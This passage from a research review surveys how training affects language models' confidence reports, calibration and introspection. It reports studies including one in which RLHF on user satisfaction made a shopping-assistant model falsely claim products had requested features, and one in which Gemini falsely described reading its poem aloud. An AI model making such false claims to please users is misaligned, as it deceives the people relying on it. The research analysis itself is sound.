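where H is the entropy over the options and M is the number of options. Consistency is 0 if the model spreads its probability evenly and 1 if it puts everything on one option. With 97% on one of four options and 1% on each of the others, consistency is 0.88. Accuracy is then 0.97 if the favoured option is right and 0.01 if it is wrong, so confident errors show which of the two a report follows.

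Before training, the researchers asked the models to write their chance of being right as a percentage. These numbers had an average correlation of 0.04 with accuracy. The researchers then added low-rank adapters and a linear probe at the end of the network and trained both to predict accuracy. On the held-out topics, the correlation rose to 0.73.

What the trained confidence followed depended on the questions, as the results for Qwen3.5-9B show:

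| Correlation with trained confidence | Accuracy | Output consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Medical questions, probe at the end | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Arithmetic, probe at the end | 0.99 | 0.84 |
| Medical questions, probe in the middle | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| Arithmetic, probe in the middle | 0.86 | 0.88 |

On the medical questions, confidence was high whenever the model had settled on an answer, even a wrong one. It never fell below 25%, the accuracy of guessing, even on the many questions where the model's accuracy was lower. On arithmetic, the end probe followed accuracy almost perfectly, so its confidence must have been low for wrong answers the model had settled on.

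Yax and colleagues attribute the difference to how closely the test questions resembled the training data. The held-out arithmetic topic was multiplication by a one-digit number, and the training set contained harder multiplications as well as additions and subtractions of the same size. It contained nothing as similar to the ophthalmology questions. The confidence of models trained on arithmetic also switched to tracking consistency when they were tested on medical or academic questions. Across 38,581 test questions, confidence shifted steadily from tracking accuracy to tracking consistency as the distance to the nearest training questions grew (a correlation of 0.49).

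Across the datasets, confidence came to track output consistency before accuracy. The correlation with consistency peaked early in training and then stayed stable. On the academic and medical sets, confidence came to track accuracy later, and only on the training questions. By the end, it matched accuracy on those questions almost perfectly but still followed consistency on held-out topics. The models had apparently memorised how well they did on individual questions. On arithmetic, confidence came to track accuracy more than consistency almost immediately, and this extended to the held-out problems.

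Yax and colleagues compare tracking consistency to a person reading their own state of mind, and tracking accuracy to an observer predicting someone's behaviour from past examples. On this account, training made the model better at reading how consistent its outputs are and also taught it to predict its accuracy from its past record, as an observer would, but only the first ability carried over to new topics.

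### Confident errors on new topics

A predictor trained to predict accuracy will track consistency if it can't distinguish confident errors from confident right answers. Suppose a model puts 97% on one option in each of 100 questions, and that option is right in 70 of them. If nothing in the hidden states separates the 30 errors from the right answers, the best prediction for every question is the average accuracy, 0.7 × 0.97 + 0.3 × 0.01 ≈ 0.68. For questions where the model spreads its probability evenly over four options, the best prediction is 0.25. These predictions rise with consistency, never fall below chance and are much too high for the 30 errors. The medical results show the same pattern.

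Consistency may therefore be the best available guide to accuracy when the model has no record for the topic. Yax and colleagues similarly argue that a model can hold a false belief as firmly as a true one. If so, we can't expect confidence training to expose misconceptions on unfamiliar topics, which semantic entropy also fails to detect. The result also fits Kumaran's commitment account, since a model with concentrated answers presumably commits more readily.

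### The probe in the middle of the network

A probe at the end of the network sits just before the output probabilities, which directly determine consistency, so it might only be picking up those probabilities. To check, Yax and colleagues retrained every model with the probe halfway through the network. The correlation between confidence and accuracy on held-out topics fell from 0.73 to 0.55, but confidence still followed consistency on the academic and medical questions. On arithmetic, confidence mostly stopped tracking accuracy. The effect of distance from the training data also mostly disappeared (a correlation of 0.07).

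This suggests that information about consistency is available by the middle layers, while learned information about accuracy depends on later ones. But a probe in the middle leaves the adapters only half the network. Yax and colleagues doubled the adapters' rank to keep the number of trained weights the same, but the adapters still had only half the layers. Learning how a model does on particular multiplications may simply take more steps of computation than half the network allows.

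The study bears only indirectly on stated confidence, because the trained confidence report comes from a probe rather than from words the model writes. The 0.04 came from written percentages and the 0.73 from the probe, so the increase combines the effects of training and a change in format. A probe fitted to the untrained models' hidden states would have separated the two effects. The adapted model also can't answer questions any more, so its confidence is a prediction about the original model. The study therefore can't test whether the adapted model's decisions changed along with its reports.

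### Training reports to match consistency

If output consistency is the signal that generalises, training a model to report it directly might transfer well. Liu, Caciularu and colleagues tried this with four models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026). They mainly rewarded the model for stating confidence that matched how much its sampled answers agreed, and also rewarded accuracy, calibration and format. The model also predicted how well its confidence would match its consistency. Among responses where confidence matched consistency better than average, training gave more weight to those where this prediction was accurate.

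The researchers trained on 2,000 PopQA questions and tested on ten question sets, including mathematics and science. Their score for the match between confidence and consistency runs from 0 to 1:

| Average match over ten sets | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| Without the extra weighting | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| With the extra weighting | 0.84 | 0.83 |

Without the extra weighting, Qwen reached 0.75 on PopQA but only 0.20 on one of the other sets, so rewarding a model for matching its confidence to its consistency doesn't guarantee that the two will match on other kinds of questions. With the weighting, the average was at least 0.80 whichever of four question sets Liu and colleagues used for training.

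The match can improve because the report moves towards the consistency of the answers, or because the answers become more or less consistent. In this study, Qwen's Brier score, which compares sampling consistency with accuracy, improved from 0.31 to 0.19, although accuracy rose only from 55% to 57%. The consistency of Qwen's answers must therefore have changed, so training altered its internal uncertainty, in the sense of output consistency, as well as its words. Some of that change may come from the supervised training on output format that preceded the reinforcement learning.

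### Rating one question and comparing two

*Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, by Steyvers, Belem and Smyth, tests whether training stated confidence carries over to new questions and tasks. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-70B. For each training question, they sampled several answers, measured how many agreed with the most common one, and used as the label how often answers with that level of agreement were right. The label was therefore output consistency, rescaled to match accuracy. Training without the rescaling gave almost the same AUROC but an ECE that was 0.27 higher, so the rescaling changed the confidence values but barely changed how well they separated right answers from wrong ones.

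The training questions covered academic subjects, school mathematics and trivia. The table gives the AUROC of GPT-4.1-mini's stated confidence on three kinds of question that weren't in the training data:

| Training | Misconceptions | Medicine | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| Rating single questions | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| Comparing two questions | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.58 |
| Both | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.66 |

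Training on ratings improved how well confidence ranked answers in all three new domains, but only by 0.04 to 0.06, compared with 0.11 to 0.24 on new questions from the training domains. In the training domains, accuracy hardly changed, so the gains are unlikely to come from errors that were easier to detect. Expected calibration error (ECE) fell in medicine and law but rose from 0.10 to 0.18 on misconceptions. A confidence scale fitted to ordinary questions may not suit misconceptions, where consistent answers are often wrong.

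In the comparison task, the model sees two questions, has to pick the one it is more likely to get right, and then answers both. Training on comparisons didn't improve the ratings, as the table shows. Training on ratings made the model slightly worse at picking the question with the more consistent answers. Overall, the model got neither better nor worse at picking the question it then answered correctly, though it improved in medicine and law and got worse on misconceptions.

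Training on both tasks gave the best ratings, but its effect on comparisons varied by model. Relative to training on comparisons alone, it raised agreement with sampling consistency from 0.67 to 0.73 in GPT-4.1-mini and lowered it from 0.69 to 0.66 in Llama-3.1-70B.

Steyvers, Belem and Smyth conclude that models learn rating and comparing as separate routines rather than basing both on one uncertainty signal. The results do count against a large improvement in an estimate that both tasks use. But the two routines could still draw on the same hidden states, with training improving how the model uses them for ratings but not for comparisons. The tasks also differ in timing. The model makes its comparison before answering either question but gives a rating alongside an answer, so the rating may draw on information that doesn't exist yet at the comparison. Training does carry over between some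 other tasks, since training Llama-3.1-8B to delegate questions improved its stated confidence.

### Judging knowledge in a separate prompt

Park, Meyerson and colleagues use a different design in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*. They ask a trivia question in one prompt and ask in a separate prompt whether the model knows the answer, yes or no. The second prompt doesn't include the model's answer, so the model has to predict from the question whether it would answer correctly.

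Simple agreement between the two responses would be a misleading measure. A model that answers 90% of questions correctly can reach 90% agreement by always saying yes. Park and colleagues therefore use a measure from signal detection theory,

d′ = Φ⁻¹(hit rate) − Φ⁻¹(false-alarm rate).

The hit rate is how often the model says yes for questions it gets right, and the false-alarm rate is how often it does so for questions it gets wrong. Φ⁻¹ converts each rate into a position on a normal curve, measured in standard deviations. A d′ of 0 means that the model is equally likely to say yes whether it gets the question right or wrong. The published figures for Qwen2.5-3B imply that it originally said yes for 23% of the questions it got right and 15% of those it got wrong, which gives a d′ of 0.29. After training, the rates were 71% and 31%, which gives a d′ of 1.02.

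The training method, ESMA, creates many copies of the model with random noise added to the weights and scores each copy on both prompts. It then moves the weights towards the copies that scored best, without computing gradients. A copy earns 2 points for a yes with a right answer, 0 for a yes with a wrong answer, and 1 for any no. In five models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, d′ rose from 0.04–0.64 to 0.89–1.02. Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy also rose from 36% to 51%, which may have made its remaining errors easier to predict. Higher accuracy can't be the main explanation in Qwen2.5-1.5B, where accuracy fell by one percentage point while d′ rose from 0.20 to 0.93.

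The improvement carried over to a prompt that ESMA training never used, which lets the model reply "I don't know" instead of answering. Park and colleagues measured how often the correctness of the model's original answer matched both its yes-or-no report of whether it knew the answer and its choice to answer under the new prompt. In Qwen2.5-3B, this three-way agreement rose from 29% to 60%. Training on yes-or-no reports therefore also changed the model's decisions about when to answer, which is evidence that the effect was not limited to one form of words. The model could still have learned which questions are hard and used that for both its reports and its decisions.

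In one control, Qwen2.5-1.5B learned fictional facts before ESMA training. On the fictional questions, d′ rose from 0.20 to 0.65 while accuracy stayed at about 51%, which makes it less likely that the model was using real-world topics as a substitute for assessing whether it could recall the answers. However, the researchers had taught the model half of the fictional question-answer pairs, and it got about half of the questions right. If the questions it got right were mostly the ones it had been taught, it could have done well by recognising those questions, without assessing its recall. Even so, recognition depends on the model's own training history, which can't be inferred from the wording of the question alone.

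*Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026) tests for transfer to decisions less similar to the training task. It trains models on comparisons of reasoning quality in mathematics, then tests whether they decline questions whose sources conflict. When the sources had no consensus, models with this training abstained more than 35% of the time, against 17.9% for one of the alternatives. The untrained models abstained even more often, at 42.1%, because they also declined many answerable questions. More abstention is therefore evidence of better self-assessment only if the model still answers the questions it can.

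### Changes in reasoning after training on numbers

Training on confidence numbers can also change the text that comes before them. In *Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification*, Jang, Choi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-1.5B on school mathematics. The models reasoned, answered and then stated their confidence. The target confidence was the share of ten sampled answers that were correct, and the loss covered only the confidence tokens, so nothing rewarded careful reasoning. After training, 20% of Llama's responses included self-checking, such as recalculating a step, up from under 1.5%. Its average response grew from 227 to 289 tokens, and responses with low stated confidence were the longest.

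Relabelling the final number couldn't change text that the model had already written. But the weights that training adjusts are active at every token, so an adjustment that improves the number can alter the reasoning as a side effect. A control with random labels shows that the content of the labels mattered. In that control, responses were 49 tokens shorter than with the real labels, which removes most of the increase in length, and accuracy was 2.1 points lower. ECE was about 0.11, only 0.05 higher than with the real labels. The untrained model's ECE was 0.21, so labels with no information about the question still removed nearly half of the calibration error.

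The improvement in ranking transferred unevenly:

| AUROC of stated confidence | Llama-3.2-3B before | After | Qwen2.5-1.5B before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (training set) | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| Harder mathematics | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Science questions | 0.54 | 0.73 | 0.54 | 0.62 |

The training improved Qwen's ranking on school problems but not on the harder mathematics, where its ECE still fell from 0.38 to 0.26. The result on the harder mathematics is what relabelling would produce.

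Jang and colleagues interpret the longer responses as the model checking its work when it is uncertain. But the model states its confidence after reasoning, so a long or hesitant response could cause the low confidence, rather than both resulting from the same uncertainty. Some low-confidence responses got stuck in repetitive loops, which would be a good reason for low confidence. The researchers also asked for confidence before the reasoning and found a similar calibration curve. They conclude that the model relies on internal uncertainty. However, two sets of confidence reports can have similar calibration curves and still rank individual answers differently, and confidence stated before reasoning could reflect only how hard the question looks.

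### Recovering confidence from the reasoning text

The reasoning text alone can contain enough information for a good confidence estimate. In *Read Your Own Mind*, Podolak and Verma (2025) tested DeepSeek-R1-32B, a reasoning model that they gave no confidence training, on 270 questions. The model's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.56 when it answered without reasoning and 0.851 with about 3,400 tokens of forced reasoning. They then gave only the reasoning text to another model, GPT-4o-mini, and had it estimate which answer DeepSeek would give. The entropy of these estimates identified DeepSeek's errors with an AUROC of 0.841.

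Podolak and Verma conclude that the model has no uncertainty signal it can read directly, and that its confidence summarises the alternatives it has written down, but their evidence supports a weaker claim. The correlation between the reader's scores and DeepSeek's confidence was only 0.57, so the reader recovered a signal of similar quality, not the same one. The prompt had also told DeepSeek to keep re-evaluating its confidence as it reasoned, so the text may have included its own confidence judgements. Internal uncertainty could also be what led the model to write down alternatives. Finally, poor confidence without reasoning shows that the model didn't report a signal it could read directly, not that it lacked one.

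Confidence training could therefore work partly by making a model write out its doubts, as may have happened with Guo and colleagues' Llama model. To measure this effect, researchers could give a separate reader the model's reasoning from before and after training and ask it to estimate how likely each answer is to be correct. If the reader's estimates improved as much as the model's own, the text would contain most of the information behind the gain. If only the model's estimates improved, training must have changed how it uses the text or given it access to information outside the text.

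### Inferring internal change from transfer

If trained confidence reports still work on new topics, they don't depend only on cues specific to the training topics, but they may depend on more general cues. Rare names, long calculations and implausible answers are warning signs in almost any subject, and a model can learn to respond to them without using its internal uncertainty. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* acknowledges that a report can separate right from wrong answers on new questions without any change in the model's underlying ability to assess itself.

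Comparing a model with other models tests more directly whether it uses information about itself. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) finds that models do not consistently predict their own correctness better than another model's, with or without fine-tuning. In *Masked by Consensus* (2026), probes on another model's hidden states or on general text embeddings predicted a model's correctness on full mathematics test sets as well as probes on its own hidden states did. On factual questions, the model's own hidden states had a small advantage over text embeddings. Full test sets may hide a real difference, because models tend to get the same questions right and wrong.

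Failure to transfer is just as ambiguous, because the internal signal may be specific to a domain. Kale found that predictors based directly on hidden states carried over between similar question sets but gave inconsistent results across factual recall, logic and mathematics. These predictors didn't use the model's stated confidence, so a weak link from hidden states to words can't explain the inconsistency.

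Confidence training could transfer to a model's decisions, because *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* shows that internal uncertainty already affects whether models abstain. But models can be rigid in how they turn uncertainty into decisions. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) finds that models keep answering when the penalty for errors becomes severe, even where abstaining based on their own stated confidence would have avoided large losses. Training could therefore improve such a model's internal estimate of its uncertainty without changing its decisions.

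A sharper behavioural test would train two models, A and B, to predict whether A will answer a question correctly, using the same record of A's successes and failures. Both would then make predictions on an unfamiliar topic, and the comparison would include only questions that one model answers correctly and the other doesn't. Signs that a question is hard for models in general would be much less useful on these questions. If A predicted its own results better than B did, A would probably be using information specific to itself. The test wouldn't show whether training had improved A's internal estimate or only made A better at reporting the estimate it already had.

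## Training that separates the report from the internal state

Most of the training that turns a base model into an assistant is not meant to improve its confidence reports, and it could separate stated confidence from internal uncertainty. The internal signal of uncertainty might remain without affecting the report, or it might weaken. The signal and the report might also shift together, making the model overconfident in both its probabilities and its words. Stated confidence and internal uncertainty can be decoupled, meaning that they vary independently, only if the internal signal remains.

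### Answer probabilities after post-training

Developers usually turn a base model into an assistant by post-training it. They fine-tune it on example replies and then apply reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a reward model trained on people's preferences scores its replies. The best-known early evidence that post-training harms calibration is OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, where the base model's answer probabilities matched its accuracy closely and the post-trained model's did so much less well. Answer probabilities are a measure of internal uncertainty, so the internal signal itself had become less calibrated.

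In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) repeated the comparison with six pairs of open models on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. They measured the probability of the answer token and asked each model for a percentage confidence in each of the four options in turn.

| ECE on MMLU | Answer probability, base | Answer probability, post-trained | Stated percentage, base | Stated percentage, post-trained |
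|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.07 | 0.17 | 0.35 | 0.51 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.41 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.40 | 0.68 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.71 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.52 | 0.68 |

Both measures got worse in every model. For answer probabilities, the training itself added 13 points of ECE on average, and putting the question in the chat format that assistants normally use added less than 3 more. The ECE of the stated percentages is so high partly because three quarters of the options the models rated were wrong. A model that stated 95% for every option would have an ECE of 0.70, and the post-trained Qwen and Gemma models came close to that.

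The answer probabilities and the reports therefore shifted together, towards overconfidence. But ECE can't show whether the probabilities lost information or only became more extreme. Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *BaseCal*, provide figures that help to separate these. They took the answers of post-trained models and computed confidence, as the average probability of the answer's tokens, in several ways. The results for Llama-3.1-8B were:

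| Source of the confidence | ECE, TriviaQA | Brier, TriviaQA | ECE, MMLU | Brier, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post-trained model | 0.173 | 0.209 | 0.107 | 0.215 |
| Post-trained model, flattened | 0.023 | 0.170 | 0.031 | 0.202 |
| Post-trained hidden states, mapped to the base model's | 0.039 | 0.185 | 0.034 | 0.150 |
| Base model reading the same answers | 0.031 | 0.172 | 0.038 | 0.147 |

Flattening uses a single fitted number, the temperature, to make all the output probabilities less extreme. On TriviaQA this matched the base model's Brier score, so post-training had mostly made the probabilities too extreme without removing the information in them. On MMLU the flattened probabilities were as well calibrated as the base model's, but their Brier score was much worse, which means they separated right answers from wrong ones less well than the base model's did.

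The post-trained model's hidden states kept more of the information needed for calibration than its output did. Tan and colleagues fitted a linear map from these hidden states to the base model's, then passed the result through the base model's output layer. On MMLU, this recovered nearly all of the base model's advantage in calibration. The map's only input is the post-trained model's hidden states, so they must still contain most of the information, although, as with any probe, the map may have learned some of the pattern from its own training data. The base model is also an imperfect reference, with an ECE of 0.25 for the same Llama model's answers on Natural Questions.

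### The truth direction before and after post-training

In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B simple true and false statements, for example about which country a city is in, and had them reply "TRUE" or "FALSE". They then subtracted the models' average hidden state for false statements from the average for true ones to get a direction they could use as a probe.

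A probe built on the base Llama model also worked on the instruction-tuned version. Across six sets of statements, its accuracy ranged from 2.3 points below to 3.8 points above that of a probe built on the instruction-tuned model. The direction from the base model could also flip the instruction-tuned model's verdicts about as well as the direction from the instruction-tuned model could.

Du and colleagues got a very different result when they ran a similar comparison for refusal. The instruction-tuned model refused every harmless test request when they added its own refusal direction, but only 8% when they added the base model's. Their method can therefore detect when post-training changes a direction, which makes the evidence that the truth direction is stable more convincing.

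This is close to the test that is missing for confidence training, though Du and colleagues did not measure stated confidence. The result is more direct evidence that the signal survives post-training than Miao and Ungar's transferred steering directions, which concern only the stated number. However, the researchers supplied the statements, and a model may judge its own answers differently. The probe also read the hidden state just before the model wrote its verdict, so it may partly have detected the word the model was about to write.

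Du and colleagues tested whether entropy neurons explain the more extreme probabilities. These are units in the last layer that sharpen or flatten the output distribution without changing which token is most likely. The base and post-trained models had mostly the same entropy neurons with similar weights, so Du and colleagues conclude that these neurons can't account for the difference in confidence. But they compared the neurons' weights and not their activity, and the same neurons could produce sharper probabilities if earlier layers activated them differently.

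### Rewards for sounding sure

RLHF also gives models an incentive to state high confidence whatever their internal uncertainty. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) added random confidence scores to responses from a standard test set for reward models. When two copies of a response differed only in the score, the reward models consistently rated the copy with a confidence of 7 to 10 above the copy with 0 to 3, whether the response was good or bad. In two model families, stated confidence was also more concentrated near the top of the scale after preference training than before.

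The effect on calibration was less consistent. In Leng and colleagues' own training runs with Llama3-8B, ordinary RLHF lowered the ECE of stated confidence in 9 of 12 comparisons. On school mathematics with written reasoning, ECE fell from 0.44 to 0.26 while accuracy rose from 55% to 74%. A model that always stated 99% confidence would have about the same ECE at each of those accuracies. AUROC was 0.51 before training and 0.52 after, so stated confidence barely distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones at either point, and ECE fell because the answers improved.

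Leng and colleagues then changed the reward to

r̂ + 2(r̂ − Δ)(s − 0.5),

where r̂ is the reward model's score for the response with its confidence number removed, Δ is a running average of those scores, and s is the stated confidence between 0 and 1. High confidence now pays only when the response scores better than average. On CommonsenseQA without written reasoning, ECE was 0.05 with this reward and 0.17 with ordinary RLHF, but AUROC was 0.58 with both, which is the pattern relabelling would produce. The reward also isn't a proper scoring rule. It is a straight line in s, so the best report is always 0 or 1, depending on whether the model expects to beat the average. All these measurements concern the words, and the study did not look at internal uncertainty.

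Post-trained models also rate an answer more highly when it appears to be their own. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues put the same answer to the same question in either the model's turn of a conversation or the user's. In the model's turn, the stated percentage was 18 points higher on average, confidence given as a verbal label was 27 points higher, and P(True) was 16 points higher. Evidence about correctness can't explain the difference, because the question and answer didn't change. Since P(True) rose too, the bias affects the model's true-or-false judgement as well as the confidence it states. Base models have no chat turns to compare, so it's unclear whether post-training created the bias. It's also unclear whether post-training created the circuit in *Wired for Overconfidence*, because the main experiments used instruction-tuned models.

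Showing the model its own answer as if the user had written it reduced expected calibration error (ECE) by 0.10 to 0.26, depending on how the researchers asked for confidence. But most of the answers in this test were wrong, so anything that lowered confidence on all answers would have reduced ECE.

The best evidence that RLHF can make a model's statements stop reflecting an internal signal that survives training comes from a study of factual claims, not confidence reports. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B as shopping assistants before and after RLHF that rewarded user satisfaction. The user wanted a product with a particular feature, and the researchers controlled what information the model had about that feature.

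| Llama-3-8B claims that the product has the feature | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| The model's information says it does | 88% | 98% |
| The model has no information | 21% | 85% |
| The model's information says it doesn't | 12% | 68% |

Liang and colleagues also gave the models multiple-choice questions about the claims and used the probability of the first answer token as a measure of the model's belief. They define an index of indifference to truth as 1 − |r|, where r is the correlation between this belief and the model's statements to the user. RLHF raised the index by 0.285. They conclude that the model mainly became less committed to reporting the truth, rather than confused about it.

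That would be decoupling, but the index alone doesn't establish it. The correlation would also fall if the beliefs had become less accurate, or if the model made the same claim almost every time, leaving little variation to explain. After RLHF, Llama-3-8B claimed the feature in more than 80% of cases, averaged over the three conditions. The belief measure is also an output of the trained model, so applying a probe like Du and colleagues' to the same conversations would give an independent check.

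### Fine-tuning on ordinary tasks

Supervised fine-tuning can change a model's internal uncertainty even when the training has nothing to do with confidence or human preferences. Flores, Spinoso di-Piano and Cheung (*Confident in a Confidence Score*, 2026) fine-tuned six models, from small ones such as BART to Qwen2.5-14B, on translation, reading comprehension and school mathematics. They computed 12 confidence scores from token probabilities and from agreement between sampled outputs, which gave 216 combinations of model, task and score.

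Flores and colleagues evaluated each score with the prediction-rejection ratio. The ratio is 1 if discarding the least confident outputs first removes outputs in perfect order from worst to best, and 0 if it does no better than discarding them at random. They call this calibration, but like AUROC it measures ranking. After fine-tuning, the ratio got worse in 112 combinations and better in 104, with 43 of the declines and 47 of the improvements statistically significant. They conclude that the direction of the change can't be predicted from the model before fine-tuning.

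The even split is probably misleading. Some of the scores, such as entropy, are high when a model is uncertain, and their changes nearly mirror those of the probability scores. For BART on reading comprehension, the ratio rose by 0.63 for average token probability and fell by 0.64 for average token entropy, which looks like one improvement counted once as a rise and once as a fall. For average token probability alone, the ratio improved in 13 of the 18 combinations of model and task, and four of the five declines were in mathematics. Some of the improvement may reflect a poor starting point, because models often don't produce proper answers to a task they haven't yet learned.

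A second analysis followed individual outputs during training. Confidence, measured as average token probability, tended to rise with each pass through the data, whether or not the output improved. For Llama-3.1-8B on reading comprehension, confidence rose while quality fell in 51% of test examples, and confidence fell while quality rose in 12%. Confidence was also slightly higher for examples that resembled the training data. The token probabilities therefore reflected familiarity with the training set as well as the quality of the answer.

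This is evidence that ordinary fine-tuning changes the signal itself and sometimes improves it. Flores and colleagues did not collect stated confidence or probe hidden states, so their results don't show whether a model's reports would have reflected the change.

### Rewarding what a listener accepts

A model can also learn to express confidence from the way its words affect someone else. Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *LACIE*, sampled ten responses to each of 10,000 trivia questions and showed them to a second model, the listener, which decided whether to accept each answer. They removed the answer itself from the text, so that the listener had to judge mainly by the wording. The training then used pairs of responses, ranked as follows:

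- best, a right answer that the listener accepts or a wrong one that it rejects;
- worse, a right answer that it rejects;
- worst, a wrong answer that it accepts.

With Mistral-7B, the AUROC of the listener's acceptance rose from 0.54 to 0.74. Training that favored right answers regardless of the listener's response reached only 0.58. In a test with human listeners, they accepted 17 wrong answers from the trained model and 32 from the original. The number of right answers they accepted was almost the same (30 and 31). The trained model hedged more when it was wrong and gave more detail when it was right.

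These gains show that the models' wording carried more information about correctness after training, but the study did not measure internal uncertainty. All the models were trained on responses from Mistral-7B, yet Llama3-70B's AUROC still rose from 0.53 to 0.80. This makes it less likely that the models only memorised their own record of failures. Llama3-70B could have applied a general rule, that confident wording belongs with right answers, using what it already knew about its own answers. It could also have learned which questions are hard for most models. Some of the gain may come from refusals, since the share of questions it left unanswered rose from 13% to 33%.

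Basing a model's reward on a listener's reaction does not by itself separate what the model says from what it knows. *LACIE* counts a listener's acceptance of an answer as a success only when the answer is right. *Machine Bullshit* used the user's satisfaction as the reward, which a false claim could also produce, and that training made false claims much more common.

### Training on the wrong confidence labels

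If a model learns to state whatever confidence its training labels give, wrong labels should be able to separate its reports from its internal uncertainty. The closest test of this is the shuffled control in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*. When Gemma 3 4B was trained on randomly reassigned labels, its stated confidence ranked answers no better than chance, and labels that were nearly all 95% had the same effect. The untrained model's reports were slightly better than chance, so the wrong labels may have removed what little information the reports contained.

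Training on shuffled labels also affected more than the confidence number. On MMLU, which was not in the training data, Cacioli could extract an answer from only 66 of 498 responses by the shuffled-label model, compared with 470 for the model trained on real labels. The real-label model's accuracy rose from 54% before training to 77%, while the shuffled-label model scored 56% on its readable responses. Part of the real-label model's gain may come from a more suitable answer format, and the experiment used a single training run.

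Gemma's reports no longer tracked correctness after training, but Cacioli probed the hidden states only before training, so it is unknown whether the internal signal remained. If the same probe still worked on the shuffled model, that would show that training had separated the report from an intact signal.

Inverted labels would make a clearer test than shuffled ones. Researchers could train one copy of a model to state its measured chance of being right, p, and another to state 1 − p. Both copies would need the same information to fit their labels, but their reports would rank answers in opposite orders. If a probe fitted before training still predicted correctness equally well in both copies, the same internal signal could support opposite reports, and training would have determined only how the model put that signal into words.

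## What this implies for other reports a model makes about itself

People also ask language models why they gave an answer, what they want and whether they have experiences. Confidence reports are easier to train and test than these other reports because they can be scored against an answer key. A model that states 70% confidence in a wrong answer gets a known Brier penalty, whatever happened inside it. No answer key exists for a claim such as "I chose this flat because it was quiet".

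Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to write a short poem about elephants and describe its creative process. The description included reading the poem aloud several times and adjusting the rhythm. The model can't read aloud, so that part was false. Other parts, such as picturing the elephants on the savanna, are too vague to check against anything in the network. Comșa and Shanahan conclude that the model was imitating the way people describe their writing. Training that rewarded plausible descriptions would improve the imitation.

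Even for confidence, an answer key only indirectly checks whether a model's report reflects its internal state. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, point out that accurate confidence shows that a model can tell whether its answers are right, not that it knows its own internal operations. In some experiments on other self-reports, researchers can check the report directly against an internal fact because they put that fact into the model themselves.

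### Tests for introspection

Comșa and Shanahan call a self-report introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and that state causes the report. A model's account of how it wrote a poem fails this test. A report of its sampling temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it picks each token, can pass. They asked Gemini to write a sentence about elephants and then judge from the sentence whether its temperature was high or low. In their examples, it correctly answered "low" after a plain sentence and "high" after a wild one. These reports pass because the temperature affected the sentence, which Gemini then used to judge the temperature.

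In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) argue that this definition is too weak. Suppose someone takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake. The person can now report a fever accurately, and the fever caused the report, but they learned about it only by reading a thermometer. Song and colleagues therefore require a model to learn about its internal states more reliably than an outsider could with the same amount of computation or less. Otherwise, asking the model has no advantage over asking an external evaluator.

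In a repeat of the temperature experiment, four GPT and Gemini models wrote factual, neutral or "crazy" sentences on request. The models nearly always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual one, whatever the real setting. In a second experiment, models judged their own temperature no better than other models did when given the same prompt and sentence.

The reports in that second experiment were no more accurate than chance, so they also fail Comșa and Shanahan's accuracy requirement. Temperature is also a poor test of privileged access. It takes effect after the network has computed its scores for the next token, so it affects the hidden states only through the text already written. A model could fail this test and still have good access to its uncertainty about an answer.

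Comparing how well a model and another model predict the first model's errors can mislead as a test of self-knowledge. If the other model knows more facts, it can predict the errors by checking the answers, without knowing anything about the model that gave them. That may be why Mistral 7B predicted LLaMA-2 7B's errors better than LLaMA-2 7B did in Kapoor and colleagues' study. A fairer comparison would have both models predict something about the first model itself, such as how much its sampled answers vary.

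*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) adds two requirements for introspection to accuracy and causation. The state must influence the report internally, without passing through text the model has written, which rules out the temperature example. The model must also represent that it is in that state, instead of just turning the state into words. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) likewise argues that privileged access isn't enough. A program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever its activations exceed a threshold would have privileged access, but Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel wouldn't call that introspection.

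Someone deciding whether to ask the model or use an external evaluator needs Song and colleagues' comparison. The causal test is more useful for finding out whether confidence training changed more than the model's words, because it can detect a stronger readout, which can happen even if the model doesn't represent its own uncertainty as such.

### The Delegate Game

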